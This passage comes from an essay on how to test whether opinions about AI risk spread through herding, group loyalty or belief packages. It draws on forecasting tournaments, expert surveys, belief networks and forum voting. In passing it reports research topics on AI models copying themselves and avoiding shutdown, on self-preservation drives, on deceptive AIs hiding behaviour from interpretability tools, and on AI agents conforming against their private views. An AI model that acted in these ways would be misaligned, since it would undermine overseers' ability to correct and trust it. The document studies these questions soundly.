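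4. Average the two proportions. A result of 0.5 indicates no herding. A lower figure indicates herding, and a higher one indicates anti-herding, in which analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

Suppose an analyst privately expects earnings of $1.20 a share, sees a consensus of $1.00 and publishes $1.10. Earnings will exceed $1.20 half the time, so they will exceed $1.10 more than half the time. If 40 of 100 forecasts above the consensus prove too high, and 40 of 100 below it prove too low, the average of the two proportions is 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the analysts are herding.

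The averaging in the last step protects the test from shared mistakes. If an unexpected recession hits every company, perhaps 60 of the high forecasts will prove too high and only 20 of the low ones too low, but the average will still be 0.4. General optimism among analysts also cancels out. Bernhardt and colleagues designed the test to withstand shared information as well.

When they applied it, they found that analysts anti-herd, whereas Guedj and Bouchaud's *Experts' earning forecasts* had inferred strong herding in the same profession from a simpler comparison. Analysts' forecasts differed much less from one another than from the actual earnings, and the paper argued that only copying could explain this. But an unforeseen shock would also leave a tight cluster of forecasts far from the outcome, even if every analyst had worked alone. The later test allows for such shocks, so its result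 is more credible. Concluding that people must be copying because their P(doom) estimates are closely bunched is the weaker kind of inference.

Economic forecasters don't behave consistently either. Clements (2014), in *Do US Macroeconomics Forecasters Exaggerate Their Differences?*, found anti-herding in forecasts of growth and inflation, except at the shortest horizon, where forecasters herded. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) got conflicting results from several tests and found that reporting errors could explain the conflict without any imitation. In models where forecasters are merely slow to receive news, they can also appear to copy each other.

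The test can't be applied to extinction. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, every estimate above zero will count as too high, and if humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the estimates. The first step also wrongly assumes that the outcome should exceed a well-judged estimate half the time. The outcome of a yes-or-no question is either 0 or 1, so it should exceed a well-judged estimate of 10% one time in ten.

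The test could also be applied to the same people's forecasts of quantities such as the electricity AI will use in 2030, provided they can see a consensus before they answer and there are enough outcomes to count. If a camp herded on those questions, that would be a reason to suspect it of herding on P(doom) too. Finding no herding wouldn't clear a camp of that suspicion, because people who expect events to expose a bad forecast within a few years have a reason to be honest that they lack when the deadline is 2100.

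### Four months of argument

The tournament was meant to test whether argument brings people's estimates closer together. It ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with 169 participants, about half of them experts and half superforecasters. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams of people like themselves and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters worked together. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the organisers wanted participants to make accurate forecasts and to write explanations that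 would make other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could earn bonuses for persuading others.

This design is close to ideal for studying bunching because it starts with private estimates and has separate periods of contact with each side. Yet the estimates hardly bunched. The median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's estimates. There was also very little convergence within teams.

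The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the report came out in 2024. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics, mainly superforecasters, and 11 were experts worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

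The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In percentage points, that closed a fifth of the gap. In odds, the worried group's median went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times, which closed only 8% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the discussion.

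Participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5%.

### Independence or loyalty

The tournament is good evidence that experts and superforecasters don't simply drift towards the views of whoever they are talking to. They held out against four months of argument, unlike Asch's subjects, who gave way to a roomful of strangers within minutes. The lack of convergence within teams is more informative, because the second stage grouped experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and conformity should be easiest among peers.

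But loyal group members would also resist the other side. Someone might have absorbed a high P(doom) from friends years earlier and then defended it against anyone who disagreed. The two sides of the tournament did overlap with existing communities. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides.

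Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on long-run questions, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The first observation has a more charitable explanation, which is that a person can consistently expect a few ordinary years followed by very dangerous ones. The second is harder to dismiss, but people could misjudge what others believe and still have reached their own estimates independently.

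Fatigue probably explains some of the stubbornness. Participants complained in the same discussion that feedback took more than a week to arrive, that colleagues' notes were hasty and hard to follow, and that they knew most team-mates only by anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People can't be persuaded by arguments they haven't read, and anonymity weakens the pressure to please others.

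Fatigue is a poor explanation for the continued disagreement in the adversarial collaboration, where participants put in far more time and could summarise each other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. The groups seem to have started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from the many species that died out after the arrival of humans, who were more intelligent. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

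One result suggests that group loyalty alone doesn't explain the estimates. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Sceptics who only wanted to defend their side would have had little reason to give such high estimates.

However, for both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The report's preferred explanation was informational influence, because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests that the peer has learned something. That may be reasonable, but it also means that a few respected people could change a whole group's views without having any new evidence. The participants were also chosen because they disagreed strongly, so ordinary members of either community might be easier to sway.

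An experiment could help separate loyalty from independent conviction by having participants read the same argument with its author randomly labelled as a member of their own side or the other. If the label made no difference, loyalty would be an unlikely cause of the deadlock. If it did make a difference, the researcher would still have to find out whether people trusted their own side for good reasons.

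### What a repeated panel can show

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much experts disagree. It asked 339 experts for a best guess and a range of possible values on subjects such as AI's share of American working hours. Of the total variation in forecasts, 49% came from uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% from disagreement between them.

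The variance would divide evenly if, for example, half the panel expected a figure of 10, the other half expected 20, and everyone gave their own guess a standard deviation of 5. The variance within each person's forecast would be 25, and so would the variance between people's best guesses. If everyone copied the consensus, the variance between people would shrink towards zero, so these experts aren't repeating a single number. But the 51% share between people may still be lower than independent judges would show, and no one knows what share to expect from people who read the same news. The questions were also mostly about capabilities and adoption, which may arouse less group feeling than extinction.

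The ranges could provide another test for herding. According to *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, a theoretical study, experts who herd will report central values that are too similar and also overstate their uncertainty. Closely bunched best guesses with very wide ranges would therefore be a reason to suspect herding, although honest people might also give wide ranges for a technology as unpredictable as AI.

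Groups' estimates can move closer together over time, which can look like herding. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them slightly more than halved, from 0.36 to 0.17.

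Copying could have produced this, since the institute publishes the panel's results and the superforecasters could have seen that experts expected a larger impact. Nine months of rapid progress in AI could also have done so. Suppose the news justified an impact estimate of 8.3, and everyone independently moved 47% of the way there. The experts would have reached 8.07 and the superforecasters 7.88, almost exactly what happened. The superforecasters would have moved more because they started further from 8.3. The public started lower still but moved only from 7.18 to 7.25, perhaps because it had seen less of the evidence or paid less attention to experts.

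The averages also hide individual changes. Although 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Two groups' averages can move closer together while the people within each group move further apart, so a test for herding would need to compare the spread within each group across both waves. It would also need evidence that panellists were responding to one another. The institute could look for this by showing a random half of the panel the previous wave's results before the next wave.

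## Testing whether unrelated opinions travel together

Tests for bunching cover one question at a time. To find out whether people adopt whole sets of beliefs from their group, a researcher has to compare each person's answers to several questions. The most useful questions are logically unrelated to one another.

### Constraint

Political scientists use "constraint" to mean the strength of the links between a person's opinions. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined it as how well we can predict someone's other attitudes from one of them. He compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the electorate. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the average association between opinions on two domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the electorate. Between opinions on a domestic issue and a foreign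 one, it was 0.25 among the candidates and 0.11 among the electorate.

Converse thought strict logic explained little of why opinions go together. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance, but most opinions constrain each other less than that. For example, the Shakers lived plainly and apart from the world, as the Amish do, but they valued labour-saving machines and built a prototype of the washing machine. According to Converse, very few people create these combinations of opinions, and everyone else receives them as "packages". Many followers therefore know which opinions go together without knowing why.

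One simple test is to ask respondents to explain how two of their opinions are connected. People who can't explain it may have learned the pair from others. A fluent explanation is weaker evidence, because people also invent arguments for combinations they already hold.

High constraint can arise without conformity. Converse describes an experiment in which McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students. When the students answered again a week later, they were more consistent, even though nobody had pointed out the connections. Thinking about a subject seems to make people's beliefs about it more consistent. AI researchers and forum members think about AI a great deal, so their opinions would probably be more constrained than the public's even if they never spoke to one another. The fairest comparison is with people who follow the subject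 just as closely but belong to no camp.

Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022) point out in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that how we should interpret constraint depends on whether it comes from principled reasoning or from pressure. One way to investigate is to test for what Converse called dynamic constraint, by changing one opinion and seeing whether the others change too. Someone who supports licensing because they expect AI to develop its own drives should support it less if they stop expecting that.

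Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments of this kind on members of the public and political elites. Even among people whose opinions went together, changing one attitude didn't necessarily change related ones. Another experiment suggested that elites' opinions may line up anyway because other people are more likely to chide them for inconsistency, which would be normative influence. However, the experiments were about politics and used convenience samples.

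### Correlations, networks and factors

Suppose a survey asks whether AI will develop its own drives, whether governments should license the largest models, and whether technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Answers about drives correlate at 0.6 with answers to each of the other questions, and answers about licensing and worry correlate with each other at 0.36. No pairwise correlation can show by itself whether opinions on licensing and worry are connected apart from opinions on drives.

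A partial correlation can. It measures the link that remains between opinions A and B once a third opinion, C, is held constant:

r(AB, given C) = (r(AB) − r(AC) × r(BC)) / √((1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²))

If A is licensing, B is worry and C is drives, the numerator is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6, which is zero, so beliefs about drives account for the whole correlation between licensing and worry. If that correlation had been 0.5, the partial correlation would have been 0.22, and beliefs about drives would have explained only part of the link.

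Survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, which can create an apparent link where none exists. If 30% of the variation in answers about drives is noise, the two correlations of 0.6 shrink to about 0.5, but the correlation of 0.36 stays the same. The partial correlation then rises from zero to 0.14. Asking several questions about each premise reduces the problem.

A belief network maps the correlations between opinions. Each opinion is a point, and stronger correlations make shorter lines between points. Under one common rule, a line's length is 1/r², so the direct line between licensing and worry is 7.7 units long, while the route through AI drives is 5.6. The opinion that appears on the largest number of shortest routes between other opinions is the centre of the network and a good candidate for what links the opinions. Shared reasoning is a plausible explanation if the centre is a factual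 premise such as AI drives, while group identity becomes more plausible if it is a label such as "accelerationist".

Factor analysis replaces many opinions with a few underlying dimensions. When there is only one dimension, the correlation between two opinions is the product of their correlations with it, so two opinions that each correlate with it at 0.6 will correlate with each other at 0.36. The researcher still has to work out what the dimension is, which could be a belief about AI drives or trust in the people who talk about them.

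*ResIN*, which proposes an alternative, points out that belief networks inherit many of the assumptions behind such methods. For example, ordinary correlations miss relationships that aren't straight lines. If the most and least worried people both reject a moderate policy, the correlation between worry and support for the policy could be close to zero.

### Rating the logical links first

These tools treat a logical link and an arbitrary one alike, so a researcher should separate the two before looking at the answers.

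1. List every pair of opinions. Nine statements make 36 pairs.
2. Recruit judges from outside both camps and don't show them the results. Ask them a version of Hedden's question: leaving aside who believes what, how much would learning that A is true change the case for B? They answer from 0 to 10.
3. Drop the pairs on which the judges disagree widely.
4. Average the correlations for the pairs that they rated close to zero, counting a correlation as positive when it runs in the direction of the camp's package.
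5. Shuffle the answers to each question among the respondents, recalculate the average, and repeat this thousands of times. The results form the null model.

Only correlation above what the null model predicts counts as evidence. If pairs rated 8 have an average correlation of 0.45 and pairs rated 0 have one of 0.20, logical connections may explain most of the 0.45, but the 0.20 needs another explanation. Averaging across pairs protects against flukes, since about two of 36 unrelated pairs will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

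A good test among optimists would be whether people who share Andreessen's enthusiasm for fast AI also share his opposition to a basic income. In the safety communities, a researcher could test whether people who worry about AI risk also worry about factory farming, as many effective altruists do.

The judges may have absorbed popular ideas about which opinions go together, so they should write down the connection they see whenever they give a high rating. They can also miss real connections.

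### How influence can join arbitrary opinions

*Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015) investigates why Americans' tastes correlate with their politics. The sociologists examined 22,572 pairwise correlations from the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll. Liberals were more likely to enjoy jazz and reggae and to read horoscopes. Conservatives preferred country music and often felt that a child could have made modern art. Demographic differences left much of this pattern unexplained.

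One computer model simulated people whose opinions had no intrinsic connection. The more two people had in common, the more they interacted, and the more they interacted, the more they adopted each other's opinions. This gave them still more in common. Unconnected opinions soon became correlated across the population. When demographic background also affected opinions, the same cycle turned even a tiny effect into a deep division.

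A version with only two opinions shows how this can happen. In it, half of 200 people expect an AI catastrophe and half oppose nuclear power. By chance, 54 people hold both opinions, 54 hold neither, 46 hold only the first, and 46 hold only the second, so the correlation between the opinions is 0.08. In each round, everyone talks to one person and adopts that person's view if they differ. They are four times as likely to choose any given person who agrees with them on both subjects as any given person who agrees on only one, and they never choose someone who disagrees on both.

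If each round follows the averages, the correlation rises to about 0.5 after ten rounds and 0.9 after fifteen. Half the people still expect a catastrophe and half oppose nuclear power, but the two groups now contain almost the same people. If people were only twice as likely to choose someone who agreed on both subjects, the correlation would stay at 0.08. So influence makes the two opinions strongly correlated here only when people have a strong enough preference for similar company.

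If slightly more people had held mixed views at the start, the opposite package would have formed. Arbitrary packages should therefore differ between periods, or between communities that have little contact. Converse gives the example of the American temperance movement, which seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans by the 1960s but had important alliances with the urban left some eighty years earlier. A researcher could compare AI packages across countries in the same way. If people who worry about AI tend to oppose nuclear power in one country and support it in another, a logical connection between the two views is unlikely to explain the pattern.

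Such packages of opinions can extend beyond a movement's keenest members. In a later simulation, reported in *Effect of Network Homophily and Partisanship on Social Media*, alignment across issues spread to moderates when people formed networks with others like themselves (homophily).

These models show that influence could produce a package of opinions, not that it did. For lattes, later research came close to confirming an explanation that DellaPosta and colleagues had dismissed, a joke by the comedian Stephen Colbert implying that liberals simply prefer foreign things. Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* (2018) reports that local availability, income and gender all predicted latte drinking but couldn't explain why liberals did more of it. Attitudes to globalisation explained the difference best, because conservatives tended to avoid foreign-sounding products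 in general.

Opinions about AI that judges rate as unrelated could still be linked by trust in markets or in scientific experts. Most judges would have missed the link between lattes and politics in the same way. A survey should therefore measure a few broad attitudes like these so that the analysis can hold them constant.

### What Field's survey found

The closest existing data on AI come from Field's survey, which found the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" packages. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers.

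Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 existing interviews with AI experts, then reworded the most common ones into the nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
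|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
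| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field drew a belief network that linked two opinions if they correlated at 0.25 or more. The "tool" cluster contains the belief that the risks are overstated and a preference for building AGI soon, as well as the statements about goals and off switches.

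Most of these links make logical sense, like those in the "agent" cluster. A machine with no goals has no reason to resist an off switch, and a machine that people can always turn off is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risks are overstated has less reason to delay AGI. Outside judges would probably rate most of these pairs of opinions as closely related, so the clusters are weak evidence of conformity.

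The opinions within each cluster are also fairly loosely connected. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed with statements from both clusters, since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated (the "tool" cluster) and 77% agreed that researchers should worry about them (the "agent" cluster).

The statement on moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, best tests whether unrelated opinions are correlated, because whether an AI's welfare matters has little bearing on whether it will cause a catastrophe. Field found that answers to this statement correlated only minimally with answers to the others, which counts against experts in general adopting their opinions about AI as a package. Safety researchers were also about as likely as academics to agree that safety work slows progress, even though group loyalty should affect answers most when the question is about the value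 of the group's own work.

### How far to trust the numbers

In Field's table, safety researchers average 4.29 on support for the moral status of AI and academics average 3.29, although Field writes that support was similar across the professions. This one-point gap, equal to 0.85 standard deviations, may be partly due to chance. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh (4.29 is 30/7 and 1.57 is 11/7), which suggests that only seven of them answered, although 9.3% of 111 would be about ten. If that inference is right, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.9 points, so we can't tell whether concern for AI welfare goes along with the safety researchers' other views.

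A different worry is that the clusters come from mixing safety researchers with everyone else. Two groups with different averages can produce a correlation in the combined sample even if the opinions are unrelated within each group. The size of that correlation is

r = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

where p is one group's share of the sample, and d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the groups on the two statements, in standard deviations. Compared with academics, safety researchers scored 1.43 standard deviations lower on "risks are overstated" and 1.24 lower on "we can always turn AIs off". If we treat everyone else as academics, the correlation is 0.093 × 0.907 × 1.43 × 1.24, or about 0.15.

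That is below Field's cut-off of 0.25, so differences between the groups probably don't fully explain the link, and other experts probably connect the two opinions too. But in a sample of 111, a true correlation of 0.15 would reach 0.25 by chance about one time in seven.

Field describes the relationship between unfamiliarity with jargon and low concern as strong, but the correlations are weaker than that. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Even a strong correlation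 would be hard to interpret, because knowing a camp's terms can also be a sign of belonging to it.

### The reading experiment

Field also tried to change the experts' minds. Each participant rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three of the passages were an explanation of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction, served as a baseline.

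Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and very different passages had similar effects. Field sees this as a sign of robust worldviews and suggests that people may be defensive.

The experiment was too small to support much of a conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and few five-minute readings have an effect that large. Experts who already know the arguments also have little reason to change their minds, whether or not they first got their views from their peers.

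A larger experiment could test dynamic constraint directly by giving people an argument about one belief, such as whether an off switch would work, and measuring whether they also changed the opinions that depend on it. If the argument changed their view of off switches but not their view of catastrophe, they probably hadn't derived one from the other.

### Estimates for different catastrophes

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated dangers with less obvious connections. Whether people lose control of an AI has little to do with whether governments fire nuclear weapons, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Its announcement describes the predictions as "highly correlated" but gives no coefficients, so we can't tell whether the correlations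 are stronger or weaker than those in Field's survey.

Some people may worry about AI because they are pessimistic in general. A commenter on the announcement proposed giving participants personality tests and expected those worried about AI to score higher on neuroticism. But general pessimists would presumably make extreme short-run forecasts too, and Karger and colleagues noted that the people most worried about AI didn't. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute also reported no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Pessimism could still be limited to the distant future, where events would take longer to correct it.

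A more likely cause is that people differ in how they use small probabilities. One person may treat 1% as the lowest number worth giving, while another will go as low as 0.001%. The first will give higher estimates for every unlikely disaster, even if they are no more worried. If these habits account for half the variance in estimates on a logarithmic scale, and views about the particular dangers are independent, estimates for any two risks will correlate at 0.5. The habit would hardly affect accuracy scores, because 1% and 0.001% are both nearly perfect forecasts of something that doesn't happen.

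The median estimates look as if they could reflect something like this. The institute found that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but it measured the gaps in percentage points. The ratios were similar for the two risks. AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters' median. For nuclear war, the specialists' median was about seven times the superforecasters' (0.55% versus 0.074%), according to figures that another commenter compiled. However, the AI and nuclear specialists were different people, and each group may just have been especially worried about the danger it had chosen to study.

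To test whether some people tend to give high or low numbers whatever the topic, a researcher could ask the same people about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and control for those answers. Any correlation that disappeared would have come from that tendency, not from views about AI or nuclear weapons.

Each participant may also have applied the same belief about how resilient civilisation is to every risk. The probability of extinction from a catastrophe is the probability that it happens multiplied by the probability that it kills everyone if it does. Suppose two forecasters both give each kind of catastrophe a 10% chance, but one thinks that one catastrophe in ten would end humanity and the other thinks one in a thousand would. The first will estimate a 1% chance of extinction from every risk and the second 0.01%, so estimates for different risks will be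 correlated even without social influence.

The tournament's overall medians give this some support. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The experts' extinction figure is 30% of their catastrophe figure, compared with 11% for superforecasters. These ratios of group medians may not match what any individual believed, but they suggest that the two groups disagree about whether humanity would recover from a disaster as well as how likely one is. Beliefs about recovery probably matter less for AI than for nuclear war, since a hostile AI might prevent survivors from rebuilding. If beliefs about resilience are the main reason estimates correlate across dangers, the correlation should be stronger for extinction than for catastrophe.

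Number habits and resilience could both contribute to the correlations, and neither requires conformity. But effective altruists often treat AI, pandemics and nuclear war as one subject, existential risk, and many of the experts had been to the movement's meetups. Some of them may have picked up high estimates for all three dangers from the movement. The organisers could check by using the private forecasts from before the discussions to calculate the correlations separately for participants who had never been to a meetup. If those correlations were just as strong, the movement's influence would be unlikely to explain them.

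## Measuring dissent and what members think the group believes

When nobody in a group argues against its main view, there may be no doubters, or the doubters may be keeping quiet. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to find out what members think privately and what they assume everyone else thinks.

### Members who reject the main claims

The simplest measure of dissent is the share of members who reject a claim central to the group's view. Researchers should pick the claim before seeing the answers, because members of any large group disagree about something.

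The safety communities disagree about some central questions. Guests at the Summit on Existential Security put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at between 5% and 95%, according to *Survey of AI safety*. The organisers also asked whether the field should put more or fewer resources into each danger, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The danger of people using AI to seize power scored +0.78 on average, while takeover by misaligned AI, the danger the field is best known for, scored −0.14. A commenter warned that some guests may have assumed a fixed budget, in which case they could have voted for less work on misaligned AI while still thinking it the greatest danger.

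Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, used polls on the Effective Altruism Forum to look for disagreement. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) opened the first round in June because people had given them very different accounts of where the alignment community stood. In the second round, in July, a panel of researchers answered 14 questions privately, and forum users then voted on those and one more.

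CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 votes, or about 96 per question, on a scale from −5 to +5. Users disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. The standard deviation was 3.1, about what random answers would give. They agreed more on a question closer to the case for AI risk, which was whether deceptive AIs could hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to inspect a model's inner workings. On that question, 84% of users said yes, while the panel averaged only +0.4.

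Privacy may not be the only reason for that gap, because the panel was also made up of different people. One commenter counted about seven of the 14 as working mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and CaML accepted the criticism. Some of the disagreement may also be about words. Another commenter told CaML that the commenter's own answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on how CaML defined its terms. The polls are good evidence that forum users will disagree with one another, but the reported results are weak evidence about whether they feel free to doubt that AI is dangerous.

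### Anonymous and signed answers

A more direct test is to ask members the same question, with a random half signing their answers and the rest answering anonymously. If 10% reject a claim when they sign and 30% reject it anonymously, about a fifth of the group is hiding its view.

It isn't clear whether social pressure raises or lowers the risk estimates people state publicly. One respondent to a survey on existential risk remembered feeling odd about giving 65% to outcomes that respected effective altruists would probably put at 10%. If others feel the same and lower their public numbers, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than signed statements. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an anonymised survey of 44 people in 2021, seems to fit this prediction, since one reader ranked its results about fourth highest among some 15 estimates. But three earlier anonymous surveys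 had produced notably lower figures, so the choice of respondents may matter more than anonymity.

Some people don't trust a promise of anonymity. A list experiment protects them by asking only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. A random half of the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "the community exaggerates the risk of extinction". If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 30% of the group agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell who they are.

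However, the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, a survey with 100 people in each half has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 3,000 people in each half, which is probably more than a specialist community could provide. There seems to be no published list experiment on AI risk.

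### How forums receive critics

Forum votes are easier to collect. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers can vote separately on whether a comment is a good contribution and whether they agree with it. LessWrong has tried the same system. If members judge arguments on their merits, a well-argued comment should win approval even when most readers disagree with it. A researcher could count how many of the comments that most voters disagree with still have positive approval scores.

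*Overall karma vs agreement karma*, an informal analysis of the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, found a strong relationship between the two scores. A commenter suggested this could be because readers overrate comments they agree with, or because true comments tend to be both useful and easy to agree with.

Another commenter suggested that the number of readers could explain the correlation between approval and agreement scores. Suppose 70% of voters approve of every comment and 60% agree with it. A comment with 10 voters will score +4 for approval and +2 for agreement, and one with 100 voters will score +40 and +20. The scores will be perfectly correlated even if no voter connects the two questions. Dividing each score by the number of votes removes this effect. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy in the forum* measures controversy from the number of votes and the ratio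 of downvotes to upvotes, but a downvote on a post can mean either disagreement or a low opinion of its quality.

Experienced users also have more voting power, so a high score may come from a few committed members. The first comment on a post may sway later voters too, although an informal LessWrong experiment by the writer Gwern was inconclusive. One reader of the 2022 analysis noticed that the comments with the highest agreement scores mostly defended the movement's leaders or their decisions against criticism. That may reflect loyalty, but arguments about leaders also attract many voters, which can raise scores.

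Anecdotes about whether LessWrong discourages dissent conflict. One user reported that more than one excellent critic of AI pessimism had cut back on posting there because it was gruelling and unrewarding. Another pointed out that the site's highest-scoring post was for a while one by Paul Christiano explaining where he thinks Yudkowsky is wrong. Christiano also thinks the danger is serious, so the score is better evidence that LessWrong users tolerate disagreement among people worried about AI than that they welcome sceptics.

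There seems to be no comparable analysis of dissent among accelerationists. Such an analysis would be harder on X, because a "like" can mean agreement, approval or amusement, and readers have no separate way to record that they disagree with a good post.

### Members who leave

Votes and surveys don't count people who have left the group. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster who argues that someone whose first reaction to the case for AI risk is "that's BS" will probably find something else to do rather than spend years building a case against it. The remaining members then see well-developed arguments for AI risk and hasty ones against it, even if everyone evaluates the arguments fairly.

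Sempere also describes social pressure to accept a blog post's claim that breaking the risk into a chain of steps gives estimates that are too low. Sempere wanted to give the claim only some weight. This is one person's account, and Sempere says it is largely a reaction to views that circulated between 2016 and 2019. Sempere still put the probability of doom at about 10%, so someone can have these doubts without thinking the risk is negligible.

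A researcher could measure departures by comparing people who publish a critical post with equally active people who publish an uncritical one, and counting how many in each group still post a year later. A higher departure rate among critics wouldn't prove that anyone drove them out, since people who stop believing in a danger have less reason to discuss it. A more informative test would be whether critics who get hostile replies leave sooner than critics who get friendly ones.

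### Asking members what others believe

With a paired question, researchers ask each member to rate a statement twice, once as "I think X" and once as "I think the community thinks X". Suppose 70 of a forum's 100 members doubt that AGI will arrive within five years, but the average member guesses that only 30 do. This kind of misjudgment is called pluralistic ignorance. It can last a long time because doubters who think they are outnumbered have a reason to keep quiet, and their silence keeps everyone's guesses wrong.

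The explanation also depends on who guesses wrong. People often assume that others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. If only the 30 believers overestimate the number of believers, they may be projecting their own view. If the doubters overestimate it too, pluralistic ignorance is the better explanation.

An experiment with AI agents shows how listening to a group can mislead its members. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in each group privately opposed a policy, but many conformed during the discussion. When opponents then privately estimated how many others were opposed, those running on the language model GPT-4o-mini guessed 66% on average, and those running on GPT-4o guessed 49%. Language models may not behave as people do, and the experimenters knew the true figure. In a real community, researchers have to estimate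 the figure from members' own answers, so its accuracy depends on the sample.

By 2021, forum users were comparing their own beliefs with their predictions of other people's. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, one participant expected an average estimate of about 17.5% and felt "a bit weird" that their own belief was some way from what they expected better-informed people to say. The reader who ranked the survey's results had also made a prediction that was much too low.

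### The AE Studio surveys

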